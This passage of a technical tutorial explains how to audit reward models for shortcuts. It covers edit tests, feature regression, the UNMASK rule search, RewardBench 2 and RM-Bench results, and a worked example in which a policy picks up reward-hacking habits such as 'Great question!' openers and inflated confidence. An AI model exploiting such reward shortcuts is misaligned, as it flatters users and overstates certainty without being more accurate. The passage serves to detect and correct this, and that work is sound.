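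Not all of this is bias, because a clear response is better than a muddled one for any question. The scores may also be erratic, since few reward models train on responses unrelated to the prompt. The test misses shortcuts that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user.

A harder version changes only one condition in the prompt. If the developer changes a request for a vegetarian lasagne recipe to a vegan one, a good recipe with cheese becomes a wrong answer. For the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues similarly had a language model alter each prompt slightly and used responses to the altered prompts as wrong answers to the original. For a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong answer describes the environmental effects.

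### Regressing the reward on features

Testing dozens of features by editing is slow, but a regression can estimate them all at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features as present or absent in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two of the features were helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted

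reward = constant for the pair + Σ β × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error

The constant accounts for everything the two responses share, including the prompt, which avoids the problem with pooled correlations. Each β estimates how much its feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.

They compared two versions of a small OpenAssistant reward model, trained with and without this dataset. The β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 without the data to 2.09 with it, while the β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The training worked as intended, but the model still favoured eloquent text.

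The version trained with the data disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, and some of those labels may be wrong. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels implied a preference, they matched the human choice 34% of the time when both versions of the reward model disagreed with people, and 86% of the time when both agreed. Either people chose badly in the disputed pairs, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo share a bias. The study doesn't show which, so a second language model is a weak check on a reward model.

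Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite about 1,600 pairs in a different tone. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only tone had a significant effect. The odds of a new mistake rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive.

A regression can adjust only for features that somebody has labelled. In the example, the regression associates each extra 100 tokens with a score 0.3 points higher. But when the developer pads responses with 100 tokens of repetition, the score rises by only 0.05, which is within the margin of error. The reward model seems to reward what longer answers contain, and a length filter would remove some of that signal.

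The developer therefore leaves length alone, and does the same with bold text and generator style because they had little effect in the edits. The opening phrase needs correcting, so the developer adds 1,800 ties between responses with the phrase and copies without it. This lowers the phrase's win rate from 75% to 56% and, in the simplified model, its reward from 1.10 to 0.25. After retraining, adding the phrase raises the score by 0.2 more than adding the control does.

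### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 control for

Two public benchmarks include some of these tests. RM-Bench takes its prompts from RewardBench but varies the style and length of the responses. A reward model that judged only style would do worse than random guessing on RM-Bench's hard set, where style favours the wrong answer.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations. This makes it less likely that a reward model scores well because its training data included the test prompts. Except in the Ties subset, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

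Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers has to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scored "green" far above "red" would do worse on Ties, and a policy trained with it could learn to answer "green" every time.

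### Step 3: Search for shortcuts nobody has named

The tests so far cover only features that somebody thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to have a language model suggest features instead. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a rule in one line of code that returns true or false. For example, a rule might check whether a response has more than 300 words. A second language model checks for rules that don't match their descriptions, and GPT-4o corrects them. The program then merges near-duplicates and runs the remaining rules on the whole dataset.

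A rule passes if it predicts a label in 70% of the data and again in the other 30%. In both parts, the odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true as when it is false. If 500 useless rules were each tested at the 5% level, about 25 would pass by chance, so Ravuru and Srivastava use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

They then check whether a trained model uses each pattern. They have GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the pattern no longer holds but the correct label stays the same. If the model's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, they count the pattern as used.

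The main test used MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the ten best went on to the rewriting test. BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten, while the closely related RoBERTa used six. Models trained on the same data can therefore learn different shortcuts, which a data audit alone would not reveal. Neither model clearly used the pattern with the strongest link to a label, although only 27 rewritten examples tested it. The search, including the rewrites, cost about $10 in fees.

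Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2 for patterns but did not test any reward model on them, so their results describe the benchmark, not the reward models evaluated on it. The last column below is derived from their published precisions and odds ratios.

| Subset | Rules that passed | Example | Share of responses that are correct: rule true, rule false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | 18%, 58% |
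| Safety | 61 | Contains an apology | 89%, 24% |
| Maths | 4 | Offers to help solve the problem "step by step" | 86%, 21% |
| Factuality | 3 | Contains section headers | 47%, 24% |
| Ties | 195 | Begins with "The", "A" or "An" | 12%, 26% |
| Precise instructions | 0 | – | – |

Some of these patterns are legitimate. In the Safety subset, the correct response is a refusal, and refusals often include an apology. The Focus result is more concerning because a reward model that simply preferred short answers would do well there. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Tulu model on two preference datasets. The best one trained on Tulu data scored 71.3% on Focus, and the best one trained on Skywork data scored 93.7%. The Skywork data may have taught better judgement of relevance, but a stronger penalty on long or heavily formatted answers could explain part of the gap.

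None of the 95 candidate rules passed in the subset on precise instructions. This is a good sign, since the correct response depends on an instruction in the prompt, such as to avoid the letter u. But Ravuru and Srivastava caution that their rules may not be able to express every surface pattern. The subset also has only 160 prompts, so a weak pattern would be hard to detect.

This kind of search misses biases that a line of code can't easily capture, such as a preference for certain topics or styles of argument.

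In the example, the developer's search proposes 300 rules, and 12 pass. One of them is the opening phrase from step 1, which shows that the search can find a known shortcut. Another is a closing offer of more help, such as "Would you like a shorter version?" It appears in 1,000 responses, 640 of which are chosen. Replacing the offer with a neutral closing sentence lowers the score by 0.4. Editing the features behind the other ten rules barely changes the score.

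Users might like these offers, so the developer asks people to compare 200 answers with and without one. They prefer the version with the offer 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The developer treats the offer as a shortcut, adds more ties and retrains the reward model. The offer is now worth 0.1.

### How well benchmark scores predict policy quality

A reward model that passes these tests may still produce a poor policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven evaluations. The correlation between the models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of their choices was 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark helps with best-of-N selection, though the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A single language model wrote all the answers. Most of the evaluations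 also have answers that a program can check, so the result is weaker evidence about shortcuts in style.

The scores were a much rougher guide in the experiment described earlier, which used PPO to train a Tulu model against 17 reward models. The scores identified the worst reward models but did not distinguish among the better ones that shared the policy's origins, whose scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. RM-Bench would probably have done no better, since its scores for the 17 reward models correlated at 0.96 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

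Wu and colleagues found a case where the usual benchmark was misleading. They trained one reward model normally and another with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after their edits.

| Subset | Ordinary: before, after | With penalty: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 90.5%, 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 66.4%, 57.7% |
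| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 78.9%, 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 84.9%, 69.1% |

The reward model with the penalty was less accurate than the ordinary one on every subset of the original benchmark, but more accurate on three of the four after the edits. It also led to better answers, both in best-of-64 selection and after a policy was trained on the selected answers. These answers won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced using the ordinary reward model. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so a comparison by people would be more convincing.

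### Step 4: Optimise against the reward model

The last step is to optimise against the reward model and examine the answers. The quickest way is best-of-N, in which the developer samples 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, keeps the highest-scoring one and compares it with a random answer to the same prompt. Best-of-N can't reveal much about features that the policy rarely produces. If a phrase occurs in 1 answer in 10,000, at most 0.6% of the selected answers can contain it. A short training run can make such a phrase common, so one is worth doing before a long run.

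The developer also needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as comparisons by people or questions with known answers. Measuring at several points in the run helps, because quality may rise at first and then fall.

Alongside quality, the developer tracks length, stated confidence and how often the policy gives up a correct answer when the user objects. To find new verbal habits, the developer counts how many answers contain each word or short phrase before and after training, then reads examples of those that increased most. This count doesn't require knowing which words to look for, unlike OpenAI's comparison of rewards for answers with and without creature words.

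Detecting a change in how often a policy uses a rare word takes a large sample. Suppose training raises a word's frequency from 0.1% of answers to 0.4%. In 2,000 answers each from the policy before and after training, the developer would expect to see the word about 2 times before and 8 times after, a difference that could be due to chance. In 10,000 answers each, the expected counts are 10 and 40, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

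In the example, the developer briefly trains one policy against the first reward model and another against the corrected one, with the same training setup. People compare the two policies' answers to 500 prompts, and both policies also answer 1,000 factual questions.

| Measure | Starting policy | First reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 240 | 290 | 285 |
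| Opens with "Great question!" | 4% | 46% | 8% |
| Ends with an offer of help | 10% | 33% | 14% |
| Average stated confidence | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 35% | 36% | 34% |
| Win rate against starting policy | – | 52% | 58% |

The corrections worked on the two features they targeted. The win rate of 58% is also clearly better than a tie, whereas 52% is not. But the policy is now 7 points more confident than the starting policy and no more accurate. The word count shows a related increase in answers containing "definitely", from 2% to 11%. The theorems on bias substitution imply that tests on fixed responses can't rule out such a side effect.

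With one run per reward model, the developer can't tell whether the corrections caused the rise in confidence, because two runs against the same reward model can also differ. The results apply only to this policy, these prompts and this amount of training. The developer postpones the full training run and repeats both short runs with three new random seeds. If the rise persists, the developer will return to step 2 and edit answers by changing only "may" to "definitely".
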